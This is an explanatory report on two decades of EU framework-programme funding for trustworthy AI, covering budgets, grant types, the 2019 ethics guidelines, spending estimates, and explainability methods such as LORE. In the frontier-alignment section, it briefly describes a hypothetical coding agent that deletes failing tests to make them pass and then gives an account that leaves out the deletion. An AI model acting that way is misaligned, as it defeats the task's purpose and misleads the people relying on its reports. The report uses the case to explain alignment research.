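# What two decades of EU framework-programme funding for trustworthy AI produced

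## What are the EU framework programmes, and what do they mean by trustworthy AI?

The European Union funds research mainly through its framework programmes. Each runs for several years with its own budget, rules and priorities, and universities, research institutes, companies and public bodies compete for the money. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each programme and runs it with the help of specialised agencies. The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it as law. The programmes cover many fields, from cancer treatment to fisheries. Since the early 2000s they have also funded work to make computer systems, and later AI systems in particular, dependable, ethical and understandable.

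During the 1970s, governments approved European research programmes one at a time, as needs came up, according to Reillon's *EU framework programmes for research and innovation* (2017), a history from the European Parliament's research service. The framework programmes take their name from the single framework that the Commission proposed for all this research in 1981 to bring national policies together, avoid duplicated effort and set common priorities. The first started in 1984, and four have run since 2002. *Evolution and/or disruption?* (Peter, Zeqo and colleagues, 2025) gives the budgets of those four at adoption, and the revised figures come from the European Parliament's fact sheet *Policy for research and technological development*.

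| Programme | Years | Budget at adoption | Average per year | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth Framework Programme (FP6) | 2002–2006 | €16.3 billion | €4.1 billion | |
| Seventh Framework Programme (FP7) | 2007–2013 | €50.5 billion | €7.2 billion | |
| Horizon 2020 | 2014–2020 | €77 billion | €11.0 billion | €74.8 billion (2015) |
| Horizon Europe | 2021–2027 | €95.5 billion | €13.6 billion | €93.4 billion (2025) |

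The yearly budget rose by 77% from FP6 to FP7, less than the total budget did, because FP7 ran for seven years. None of the sums are adjusted for inflation. Other published totals differ, usually because they include related programmes. For example, Agence Europe's *6th Programme Framework definitively adopted* (2002) gives €17.5 billion for FP6, including €1.23 billion for nuclear research under a separate treaty. The Commission has proposed a tenth programme of €175 billion for 2028–2034, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal.

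### From call topic to final review

A collaborative grant begins with a call topic, which describes the research the Commission will fund and gives a budget, expected outcomes and a deadline. The Commission publishes topics in work programmes that each cover a year or two. The main work programme for 2026–2027 is worth €14 billion, as EUbusiness reported in *EUR 14 billion for Horizon Europe to boost EU research and innovation* (2025).

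The Horizon Europe topic *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* shows how much such a text settles in advance. It is listed on CORDIS, the Commission's public database of EU research. The Commission wanted AI methods that work outside ideal conditions, detect when they have reached their limits, and explain their conclusions in a way that is meaningful to the user, all with an acceptable loss of accuracy and efficiency. It suggested technical routes, including fine-tuning foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks) and neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, but applicants could choose others. They had less freedom in organising the work. The Commission expected them to involve experts from every relevant discipline, with the social sciences and humanities where appropriate, to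 measure their own progress against indicators, to take part in a related innovation competition and to share results through an EU platform.

Organisations that want the grant form a consortium of at least three partners from three countries, according to Aarhus University's *Funding Schemes*. Partners can come from member states or from associated countries, which are non-EU states that take part by agreement. The European Parliament counted 20 associated countries after South Korea joined. One partner acts as coordinator and deals with the Commission on behalf of the rest.

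The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) sets out the rules for proposals. The consortium submits its proposal online, normally in no more than 40 pages, and the system hides any excess pages from the evaluators. The proposal must include a plan for spreading and using the expected results. Outside experts score the proposals. Reillon gives a success rate of 18.5% for FP7 and 11.6% for the first years of Horizon 2020.

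The winners sign a grant agreement, a contract that sets out who will do what, by when and for how much. Some listed participants, called associated partners, do not sign it and have no right to charge costs to the grant, so a company's name on a project website does not prove that it received EU money.

The agreement also lists the deliverables, which are the reports, datasets, software or other items that the consortium must hand in by a set month. For example, TAILOR, a network of research centres working on trustworthy AI, produced an online handbook as its deliverable D3.2, with entries such as *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission pays part of the grant in advance and more as the consortium reports on its progress and costs. After the project ends, the consortium submits a final report. Officials, often with outside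 experts, compare it with the work described in the agreement, and then pay the balance or reduce it. The payment does not depend on whether anybody still uses the software years later.

### The main kinds of grant

Six kinds of grant matter for the research on trustworthy AI.

- Research and innovation actions pay consortia to develop new knowledge or technology in answer to a defined challenge, at 100% of eligible costs according to University College Dublin's *Note on Some Types of Actions Funded by Horizon Europe*.
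- Innovation actions are closer to the market, with prototypes, tests and pilots, and cover 70% of a company's eligible costs but 100% of a non-profit organisation's.
- Coordination and support actions pay for what surrounds research, such as networking, roadmaps and policy dialogue, again at 100%, as Luxinnovation's *What is an action grant?* explains.
- Networks of excellence link many research centres through shared agendas, exchanges, training and small internal funds.
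- Doctoral networks, which belong to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions for researchers' careers, train PhD students across several organisations and countries.
- ERC grants, from the European Research Council, go to one lead researcher (or, in one scheme, a few) for a subject of the researcher's own choosing, with scientific excellence as the sole criterion.

Aarhus University puts the typical grant for a research and innovation action at €2–10 million, and gives the same range for an innovation action. Research and innovation actions usually last three to four years, and innovation actions two and a half to three. Many topics also set the technology readiness levels (TRLs) at which a project should start and end. The scale runs from 1, for an observed basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in use. Innovation actions normally aim for higher levels.

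The types of funding have changed over time. Networks of excellence began in FP6, and the Commission abolished them during FP7, as the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation notes in *FPRI 8 «Horizon 2020» (2014–2020)*. The name returned in 2020 for networks of AI research centres, including TAILOR. The European Research Council dates from FP7, and Peter and colleagues count it among the few disruptive changes in the programmes' history because it funded basic research without requiring cross-border collaboration. Reillon found that the share of the budget going to individual beneficiaries rather than consortia tripled between FP6 and Horizon 2020, to about a third. Funding for the original type of collaborative project fell in absolute terms between FP7 and Horizon 2020, although the overall budget grew by half.

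### The 2019 guidelines and their seven requirements

"Trustworthy AI" became the EU's standard term through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that the Commission set up in June 2018 with members from universities, companies and civil society. According to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Smuha, the group's coordinator, its tasks were to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, revised the text, including its discussion of long-term risk, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

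The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" means sound both technically and in its social setting. According to the TAILOR handbook's entry on the guidelines, they start from fundamental rights, derive ethical principles from them, and turn those principles into seven requirements that a system should meet throughout its life.

| Requirement | What the group meant by it | An example |
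|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system | A radiologist sees the program's finding on a scan and can overrule it |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and has a fallback plan | A delivery robot whose camera fails stops and calls an operator |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and control access to it | A hospital limits who can open the patient records behind a diagnostic model |
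| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI | An insurer labels its chatbot as a program and logs which version gave each answer |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is open to all users, whatever their disability | An employer checks that a CV-sorting tool does not rank women below equally qualified men |
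| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits everyone, including future generations, and does little harm to the environment | A developer measures the electricity that training uses and picks a smaller model where it suffices |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the outcome, auditors can inspect the system, and people can seek redress | A person whom an agency refuses a benefit can have an official re-examine the case |

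The guidelines set out three levels of human oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, a human on the loop helps design the system and monitors its operation, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it. Having a human in the loop is practical when a judge can read every risk score before passing sentence, but not when a spam filter makes millions of decisions an hour.

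The guidelines are not binding, and their seven requirements describe desirable properties without setting thresholds. How accurate a system must be, or how much bias is unfair, depends on the use. Two requirements can also conflict, as when a fairness check needs sensitive personal data that a privacy rule would make unavailable. The group attached a list of questions to help developers apply the requirements. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. Developers or users of a system complete it as a self-assessment.

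The guidelines also came late in the period. FP6 and FP7 had ended before the expert group first met, and Horizon 2020 had less than two years left when the guidelines appeared. Researchers in the earlier programmes worked on some of the same problems under other headings, such as dependability, security, privacy or machine ethics. A search for "trustworthy AI" would miss nearly all of that work, and would pick up later projects that adopted the phrase because the call topics contained it.

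### Explainability, robustness and frontier alignment

Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable and accurate reasons for what an AI system outputs. An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan, and the bank tells the customer that a short employment history was the cause. If the model in fact gave most weight to the customer's postcode, the customer might change jobs less often for years to no effect. Outputs become harder to explain as models get larger. In the Horizon Europe topic on explainable and robust AI, the Commission acknowledged that existing methods normally cannot explain why a generative system, one that produces text or images, gave a particular output.

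Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or chosen by an attacker. For a car that reads traffic signs, mud on a sign is noise, a foreign sign design is unfamiliar, and a sticker placed to make the software misread a stop sign is an attack. A system may handle one of these well and another badly, so a claim of robustness means little unless readers know which conditions the researchers tested. This engineering sense is narrower than the meaning of "robust" in the 2019 guidelines, which also covers the social environment.

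Frontier alignment is research on making the most capable general-purpose AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Suppose a company asks an AI programming agent to make a failing set of software tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests. The inputs were ordinary and nobody attacked the system. The agent competently met the letter of the request but defeated its purpose. If asked for its reasons, it can give a fluent account that leaves out the deletion. Explainability and robustness research are both relevant to such cases, though neither field developed to address them.

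### What counts as an output

A paper or tool counts as an output of a framework programme only if its funding acknowledgement or project record names the grant. The acknowledgement, usually at the end of a paper, lists who paid for the work. Project records are on CORDIS, which the European Commission's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* guide describes as its primary source of results from the first framework programme to Horizon Europe. Many papers have several funders, so any claim that a programme funded a paper should also mention any national research council, foundation or company named in the acknowledgement.

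The rule excludes the 2019 guidelines, because the expert group was an advisory body and held no research grant, but it includes TAILOR's handbook. It also excludes popular software by a professor who once led an EU project, unless the documentation, the accompanying paper or the project record links the software to EU funding. The rule will miss some real outputs because researchers forget to name a grant or name it incorrectly. Papers probably credit grants they didn't need just as often, since a team with four grants may list all four on a paper that needed one.

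An acknowledgement therefore links a result to the funding but does not show additionality, meaning whether the result would have happened without that funding. A well-known laboratory might have written the same paper on a national grant. Evidence of additionality has to come from elsewhere, such as a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a grant.

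## How much was spent, and on what kinds of project?

The framework programmes have probably spent between €200 million and €600 million on trustworthy AI, though no official total exists. The Commission did not systematically tag AI projects before Horizon Europe, and "trust" meant different things in different programmes. In the 2000s it mostly meant secure and dependable computer networks, and the Commission funded ethics separately. By the 2020s it meant properties of machine-learning systems, such as robustness, fairness and explainability.

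### Secure networks and robot ethics, 2002–2013

Under FP6, the EU gave €140 million to 37 projects on trust and security in information and communication technology (ICT), according to EUbusiness. That is an average of about €3.8 million per project. The projects continued the previous programme's work on biometrics, cryptology and smart cards.

SERENITY received about twice that average. According to SERENITY's *An EU integrated project*, software companies, application developers and research institutions worked together on security and dependability for "ambient intelligence", the idea that computers would disappear into everyday surroundings. The EU paid €7.8 million of the €13.1 million budget, so counting the whole budget as EU funding would overstate the EU's spending on SERENITY by two-thirds.

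ReSIST, a network of excellence, was funded under the same FP6 objective, "Towards a global dependability and security framework". According to CORDIS, its members studied how very large networks of computers and mobile devices could keep working despite physical faults, design errors, users' mistakes and attacks. Robustness researchers still study most of those hazards, but now mostly in models trained on data rather than in the hand-programmed systems that ReSIST's members studied.

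The Commission funded work on robot ethics through another part of FP6, Science and Society. ETHICBOTS, a project proposed under a 2004 call, brought together researchers in AI, robotics, philosophy, anthropology and psychology. They studied three ways of joining people and machines: software agents, robots that share people's surroundings, and bionic devices inside the body. According to CORDIS, their list of issues included the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, economic and social discrimination, emotional bonds with machines, and responsibility for unintended uses in war. Several of these would fit a call topic today. ETHICBOTS was a coordination action, so the grant paid for workshops, training and a shared knowledge base more than for new technology. The University of Naples Federico II led nine partners, including the Fraunhofer Society, the French research centre CNRS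 and a theological institute in Lugano. CORDIS lists the EU contribution to each of the ten organisations as "no data".

The first 24 ICT security projects in FP7 shared about €90 million, again an average of just under €3.8 million, according to CORDIS's *First FP7 security projects announced*. They came from a call on "secure, dependable and trusted infrastructures" (Bus, 2008, *The European Commission is launching 24 new Research Projects on ICT Security*). The Commission later renamed the area "Trustworthy ICT".

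*Objective ICT 2011.1.4* (2011), a presentation for applicants, describes a Trustworthy ICT call that was open from July 2011 to January 2012 with a budget of €80 million. The Commission reserved €70 million for research projects and up to €10 million for networks and coordination. The call covered security in mixed networks and computing services, electronic identity and privacy, and data governance. According to CORDIS, an earlier Trustworthy ICT call had funded BIC, whose partners tried to align European research on trust and security with that of Brazil, India and South Africa.

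Ethics research continued at the same time. According to CORDIS, researchers in the FP7 project ETICA identified emerging technologies, ranked the ethical risks they could foresee and recommended ways to govern them. RoboLaw, also an FP7 project, examined the regulation of robots.

### AI becomes a funding priority, 2014–2020

The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, estimated how much Horizon 2020 funding went to AI by searching the titles of signed grants for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning". The matching grants came to €0.4 billion for 2014–2017 and €1.4 billion for 2018–2020, so average annual funding rose from about €0.1 billion to nearly €0.5 billion. The €1.4 billion includes €0.2 billion for recipients outside the EU. The increase followed the Commission's 2018 plan for AI, which set a target of €1.5 billion for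 2018–2020.

Universities and public research centres received most of the money. Companies received €0.8 billion, half of which went to small and medium-sized firms. Recipients came from at least three member states in 42% of the AI grants, compared with 28% of all Horizon 2020 grants. Many of the other AI grants went to a single researcher or a single company, as is common in Horizon 2020.

Only a fraction of this €1.8 billion went to work on trust. SHERPA and SIENNA, two ethics projects that covered AI, started before the expert group wrote its guidelines. In 2020 the Commission added the networks of AI excellence centres, including TAILOR. Industry associations helped the Commission plan many calls on robotics and big data, but according to the auditors they did not plan or co-finance these networks.

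### Properties of machine learning, from 2021

The meaning of trust changed over time, as the example of a hospital can illustrate. Under Trustworthy ICT, researchers might have asked whether an intruder could read or alter patient records. Researchers on an ethics project such as ETICA would have considered whether a new technology threatened patients' autonomy and who should regulate that technology. Under Horizon Europe, researchers are more likely to measure how often a diagnostic model is wrong about patients unlike those in its training data, and whether a doctor can understand its output.

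Horizon Europe's first digital call to cover trustworthy AI closed in October 2021. Ideal-ist's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, a page that helps applicants find related topics, lists the budgets and the number of proposals.

| Topic in the 2021 call | Type of grant | Budget | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency | Research and innovation | €36 million | 38 |
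| Gender, race and other biases in AI | Research and innovation | €10 million | 24 |
| Network of AI excellence centres | Research and innovation | €9 million | 2 |
| Coordination, standardisation and adoption of trustworthy AI | Coordination and support | €13 million | 3 |

These topics made up a third of a €206 million call that also covered virtual reality, disinformation and internet search. Across the whole call, the 137 proposals that passed the quality threshold requested €673 million, more than three times the budget. Competition was much weaker for the excellence network, where only two consortia applied, and for coordination, where three did.

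In the largest topic, the Commission asked for guaranteed or verifiable levels of performance, with confidence levels. Projects had to aim for TRL 4–5, roughly the stage at which a technology works in a laboratory or a realistic test environment. Applicants chose one of five research areas, only one of which was mainly about transparency. The others were new learning methods, AI that needs less energy and data, AI on small devices close to sensors, and complex systems of people and machines. A consortium could therefore receive trustworthy-AI funding for making models smaller. Any total that counts the full budgets of topics with "trustworthy" in the title will include research with little connection to trust.

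Later calls produced many more projects. The European Commission's *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics* (2024) lists them by topic, and four of the topics are closely related to trustworthy AI.

| Topic | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI for human empowerment | AI4REALNET, HumAIne, PEER, TANGO, THEMIS 5.0 |
| Efficient trustworthy AI | AI-DAPT, EXTRA-BRAIN, MANOLO, RAIDO |
| Large-scale pilots on trustworthy AI | AI4Work, FAITH, SHEREC |
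| Expanding the network of excellence centres | dAIEDGE, ELIAS, ENFIELD |

All three networks began in September 2023. ELIAS, which focuses on AI for sustainability, runs until August 2027. Its planned work includes fairness, transparency and privacy, as well as faster scientific simulations. The members of dAIEDGE work on AI in small devices and treat trust as one goal among several. ENFIELD's partners planned research on adaptive, green, human-centric and trustworthy AI.

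In June 2026 the agency that manages many of these grants, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), presented six projects that were to share a workshop on robust and trustworthy AI. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) shows how wide the category has become:

- AIXPERT's partners are developing a platform of AI agents to make other models explainable and accountable, whatever their architecture, with trials in areas such as healthcare and recruitment.
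- TRUMAN's partners work on defences against attacks on a system's security, privacy and fairness, from data collection to deployment.
- FAITH's partners are building a framework for assessing trustworthiness.
- HumAIne's partners combine neural networks with explicit rules so that people and AI can work together in settings such as healthcare and farming.
- EXTRA-BRAIN's partners imitate features of the brain, such as selective attention, to build networks that learn from few examples and use less energy.
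- TURING's partners are building generative models of physical systems such as turbulence and weather, and want the models to handle uncertainty reliably.

TRUMAN's work resembles much of the security research in FP7, except that the attacker's target is now a trained model. FAITH shows the turn towards measurement most clearly. The project started in January 2024, and the first version of its framework has more than 50 metrics and indicators, according to CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness*. The partners are testing the framework in seven pilots, from medical care and education to underwater drones and wastewater treatment.

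EU funding calls now explicitly include the safety of the most advanced AI models. The European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*, published on 17 November 2026, announces 12 topics worth €297 million, open to applicants until 18 March 2027. Four AI topics share €107 million, and their subjects include "frontier AI with safety by design", robotics, the uptake of AI in industry and AI for low- and middle-income countries. Another €112 million is for three topics on decentralised computing, infrastructure for industry and the energy use of data centres, under a heading that contains the words "trustworthy artificial intelligence services". A search by heading would count all €112 million as trustworthy AI, though very little of it belongs there.

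### Why no reliable total exists

Researchers have to reconstruct AI spending for the years before 2021 from project titles and descriptions, because the Commission had no systematic AI tags for Horizon 2020 and introduced them only for Horizon Europe. According to the European Court of Auditors, several Commission departments, executive agencies and joint undertakings with industry managed AI funds, and no body coordinated them. The EU also paid for three separate, uncoordinated classifications of AI, one of them through the Horizon 2020 project VISION.

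The records are also hard to search. Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the think tank CEPS, said that EU AI projects were too difficult to find and that some databases were out of date, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors asked the Commission for a framework to tag and track AI support across the EU budget. The Commission refused, saying that tracking climate, biodiversity and gender equality was already laborious and that another category would burden recipients and member states. That concern is reasonable, but the refusal leaves spending outside Horizon Europe hard to count.

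The official figures disagree even for recent years. According to the European Court of Auditors' announcement of its report, the Commission aimed to raise AI funding to €1 billion a year from 2021. The auditors found €1.4 billion in AI funding for 2021 and 2022 together, against a target of €2 billion. They attributed the shortfall mainly to the late start of Horizon Europe. The EU adopted the programme in April 2021 and the first main work programme followed in June, so the Commission signed very few AI grants that year.

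The European Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion for AI in calls from the same two years, under Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme, a separate EU programme that mainly pays for deploying digital technology. By this count, the Commission exceeded its target by more than half.

The auditors' €1.4 billion consists of €1.0 billion from Horizon Europe, €0.2 billion from late Horizon 2020 grants and €0.2 billion from Digital Europe. The Commission does not mention Horizon 2020 grants in its figure, so the comparable amount is €1.2 billion, which leaves a gap of at least €1.8 billion. The gap exists because the auditors and the Commission differed in when they counted the money and how they identified AI.

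The auditors counted grants when the Commission signed them, whereas the Commission's own figures counted money when it announced the calls. The call with the robustness topic closed in October 2021, and the Commission expected to sign the first grants by June 2022. With the same delay of about eight months, a call that closed after April 2022 would have led to grants in 2023, outside the auditors' period. For example, ELIAS, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD came from a 2022 call but started in September 2023.

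Digital Europe explains part of the gap in the same way. For 2021–2022, the auditors list €576 million in that programme's calls for AI testing facilities, a shared AI platform and data spaces (systems for sharing data between organisations). They found only about €200 million in signed AI grants. If the Commission included all of these calls, they account for nearly €0.4 billion of the gap.

The remaining €1.4 billion or more must come from Horizon Europe, because of timing and differences in how the Commission and the auditors identified AI. The Commission's tags cover the use of AI in every part of the programme, so a cancer project that analyses scans with a neural network could count. The auditors searched by title, which could miss AI projects. For example, TrustLLM, a project to build European language models, has the full title "Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language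 Model Technology for Europe", which contains none of the three search terms the auditors give as examples.

The title search appears to have missed a lot of AI funding, judging by other figures in the audit. Horizon 2020 spent about €1.1 billion through its partnerships with industry on robotics and big data, but grants planned with those partnerships made up only 14% of the AI grants that the auditors found, or less than €0.3 billion. Roughly three-quarters of the partnerships' money was therefore left out of the AI count. Some of it surely paid for learning systems in projects whose titles mentioned only a robot or a dataset.

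Both figures can therefore be correct. The auditors' figure is closer to what the EU had committed to recipients by the end of 2022, although it is probably too low. The Commission's figure is a better guide to what the EU planned to fund, but it does not measure spending, even though a passage in the reply describes the €3 billion as already "allocated". No published breakdown shows how much of the gap is due to timing and how much to tags.

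### A worked estimate

A cautious minimum for spending on trustworthy AI starts with the four topics in the 2021 call, whose budgets total €68 million. It is reasonable to add the 15 later projects under the four related topics in the Commission's 2024 list, plus AIXPERT and TRUMAN. Research and innovation grants usually start at about €2 million, so a low estimate for these 17 projects is €34 million.

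| Minimum | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Four topics in the 2021 call | Published budgets | €68 million |
| 17 later projects | €2 million each | €34 million |
| Total | | €102 million |

The figure assumes that the Commission spent the full budget of each 2021 topic, that all the research under those topics counts as work on trust, and that projects received at least €2 million each on average. The second assumption overstates the total, since some of the money went to energy efficiency. The total is still almost certainly too low, because it covers only Horizon Europe, omits many of its projects and values the rest at the bottom of the usual range. TrustLLM alone received €6.93 million, nearly its whole cost.

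The figure also excludes security research in the earlier programmes. The 37 projects of FP6, the first 24 of FP7 and the 2011 call come to €310 million. Little of this work concerned AI in today's sense, so including it would make the EU's investment in trustworthy AI look larger and older than it was. A reader who regards dependable software as the beginning of trustworthy AI could still add it, which would bring the total to more than €400 million.

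The upper limit on spending comes from counting all AI research, whatever its purpose. The broadest count for Horizon Europe is in Brandizzi's blog post *Horizon AI Fragmentation*. Brandizzi searched the titles and objectives of 13,674 projects in CORDIS data for a long list of terms, including "data analysis", "robot" and "supercomputer", and found 2,065 matching projects, about one in seven. The EU contributed an average of €3.16 million to each, or about €6.5 billion in total. The largest was a railway project that received €46 million.

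The European Research Council counted 1,048 projects in its portfolio that develop or use AI, worth more than €2 billion since 2007, according to Agence Europe's *ERC publishes analysis of its project portfolio from perspective of artificial intelligence*.

| Maximum | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020, signed 2014–2020 | Auditors' title search | €1.8 billion |
| Horizon 2020, signed 2021–2022 | Auditors' title search | €0.2 billion |
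| Horizon Europe | Brandizzi's keyword search | €6.5 billion |
| ERC grants since 2007 | ERC's own analysis | €2.0 billion |
| Total | | €10.5 billion |

The table counts some ERC grants twice, because they also belong to Horizon 2020 or Horizon Europe. It also misses Horizon 2020 projects without an AI term in the title, FP6 and most of FP7, and any grants that the Commission has signed since Brandizzi downloaded the data. The total is a rough count of AI research in general, and a safe upper limit for trustworthy AI, since most of these projects use AI for some other purpose. The EU planned to spend a similar amount on AI, nearly €10 billion from its budget between 2014 and 2027, according to EUbusiness.

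A range from €0.1 billion to €10.5 billion is too wide to be very useful, but two calculations narrow it. If each of the 17 later projects received as much as TrustLLM, they would add €118 million to the €68 million from 2021, for a total of €186 million. Adding the ethics projects and excellence networks of Horizon 2020 would bring the total above €200 million.

The other calculation uses the share of AI funding that went to trust. The four topics of 2021 amount to about 7% of the €1.0 billion in Horizon Europe AI grants that the auditors found for 2021–2022. Applying that share to the €8.5 billion in the table, excluding the separate ERC line, gives about €0.6 billion. This is probably too high, because the auditors' narrow search for AI grants inflates the share and Brandizzi's broad search inflates the sum it is applied to.

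The resulting estimate is €200 million to €600 million, or 0.1% to 0.4% of the combined budgets of Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe. The largest uncertainty is what counts as research on trust. Even with a complete list of AI grants, someone would have to read the project descriptions and decide, for example, whether a brain-like network that saves electricity belongs in the total.

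## What did the projects contribute to explaining AI decisions?

A research group from the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council has worked on explaining AI decisions with EU money since at least 2018. It mainly studies black boxes, models whose workings are secret or too complicated for people to follow. The group's main method, LORE, leaves the black box unchanged and explains one decision at a time from the outside. TRUST-AI, a consortium project that began in October 2020, instead tried to build models that people could read directly. The partners of XMANAI, which began a month later, wanted to bring explanations of AI decisions into factories.

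### The Pisa group and its grants

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) sorts existing methods by the type of black box and the type of explanation. It has more than 7,000 citations, according to CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*. The survey's acknowledgement names SoBigData, a project the EU funded under a call for research infrastructures. Some of the most cited EU-funded work on explainability therefore came from a grant for shared scientific facilities.

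*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, May 2018) introduced LORE. This first version lists no funder. The version published in 2019, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues), lists four EU grants: SoBigData, AI4EU, Humane AI and XAI. XAI is an ERC grant to Fosca Giannotti, who leads the group.

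The ERC awarded XAI under its 2018 call, so the group had almost certainly invented LORE before the grant began. Only the later improvements can be credited to the grant, though the project's final report on CORDIS describes LORE as the core of the work and cites the version from May 2018.

By September 2025 the grant had led to about 150 publications and 14 PhD theses, according to CORDIS. The group adapted LORE to images, time series and medical records, and developed GLocalX, which merges many explanations of single decisions into a description of the whole model.

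*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) presented a more stable version of LORE. Its acknowledgement lists five framework-programme grants and a sixth project with money from several national funders. Two of the EU projects have the same grant number, so at least one number is wrong. Anyone who adds up publications grant by grant would count this paper five times.

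### How LORE explains a refused loan

The published version of the LORE paper gives the example of a bank's model that refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. LORE must be able to send the model as many applications as necessary and record the decisions, but it does not need the model's code or training data.

The software first invents applicants who resemble the clerk. It starts with identical copies and changes them over ten rounds with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. In each round it keeps the applicants with the highest scores, swaps some of their details and replaces others at random. An applicant's score has three parts:

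- 1 point if the model makes the same decision as for the clerk
- 1 minus the distance from the clerk, on a scale from 0 to 1
- a deduction of 1 point if the applicant is identical to the clerk

An exact copy scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An applicant at a distance of 0.1 scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if the model also refuses them, and 0.9 if it accepts them. Over ten rounds, the search therefore collects close neighbours whom the model also refuses. A second search gives the point for the opposite decision and collects close neighbours whom the model accepts. Together, the searches produce 1,000 invented applicants, many of them near the boundary between refusal and approval.

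The software then fits a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, to the invented applicants and the model's decisions about them. The clerk's route through the tree gives the reason for the refusal: the applicant is 25 or younger, works as a clerk and has an income of 900 or less.

To find what would have changed the decision, the software checks every route that ends in approval and counts the conditions the clerk does not meet.

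| Route to approval | Conditions the clerk does not meet |
|---|---|
| 25 or younger, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Over 17 and up to 25, employer | 1 |
| Over 25, income of 1,500 or less, owns a car | 2 |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE reports the smallest sets of changes that would reverse a decision, known as counterfactuals. The clerk would get the loan with an income just above 900, or as an employer. Each counts as one change, although becoming an employer would require a new career rather than a modest pay rise.

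Applicants cannot make some of the changes that counterfactuals describe. In the 2022 version of the example, the tree also uses the applicant's sex, and one counterfactual is that a woman would have got the loan. Users of that version can exclude changes to features such as sex, age or race, so that applicants receive only advice they can act on. Counterfactuals about these features can still be useful to other people. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a defendant whom a model rates as likely to reoffend but would have rated as low-risk if white. A judge can use that information to question the model, even though the defendant cannot act on it.

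### LORE against its rivals

Guidotti and colleagues first tested LORE on three public datasets covering 1,000 German borrowers, more than 10,000 US defendants with scores from the COMPAS risk tool, and 48,842 people in the Adult dataset, which is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. On each dataset they trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a neural network, and a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between two classes).

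The main alternative was LIME, which gives each feature a weight instead of producing a rule. The table shows how often the simple model behind each explanation agreed with the black box on the case being explained, with LORE's score first and LIME's second.

| Black box | German credit | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
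| Support vector machine | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE scored higher in six of the nine comparisons. The published version repeats these scores to the third decimal but gives the share of data kept for testing as 30%, whereas the first version gives 20%, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

The group also compared LORE with Anchor, a method that produces rules with an estimated precision of at least 95%. They explained each decision ten times and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, where 1 means the same features every time. LORE scored higher in all nine comparisons, ranging from 0.69 to 0.87 against Anchor's 0.32 to 0.79, but Anchor's rules were more precise. Even with LORE, a customer who asked twice could get partly different reasons for the same decision, because the invented applicants differ from run to run.

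The 2022 version reduces this problem by repeating the search several times, five by default, and merging the resulting trees. Across more datasets, the group's measure of instability fell from 0.123 to 0.073. The rules also covered 74% of the invented cases instead of 49%. However, their precision fell from 99% to 77%, so the black box made a different decision in almost a quarter of the cases that a rule covered. An explanation took more than five minutes on average. The group had not tried to make the software fast, and suggested running parts of it in parallel to shorten this.

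The code for both versions is public, in separate repositories. The XAI project also has a library, XAI-Lib, for running and comparing explanation methods. Other researchers can repeat the experiments, but publishing the code does not commit anyone to fixing bugs now that the grant has ended.

### Readable formulas and factory tools

The TRUST-AI consortium, led by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, objected to adding an explainer to a black box. According to the project's objective on CORDIS, the partners wanted models that were as powerful as black boxes but fully explainable. They used genetic programming, which evolves formulas much as LORE evolves applicants. The software generates many formulas, keeps those that fit the data well and recombines their parts.

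A formula for a home's daily heating demand might be 12 + 1.5 × (18 − outdoor temperature), in kilowatt-hours. At 8 degrees it gives 27. The formula is the model, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Anyone can check the calculation and see how a colder day would change the result, and an engineer who thinks 18 is the wrong threshold can change it.

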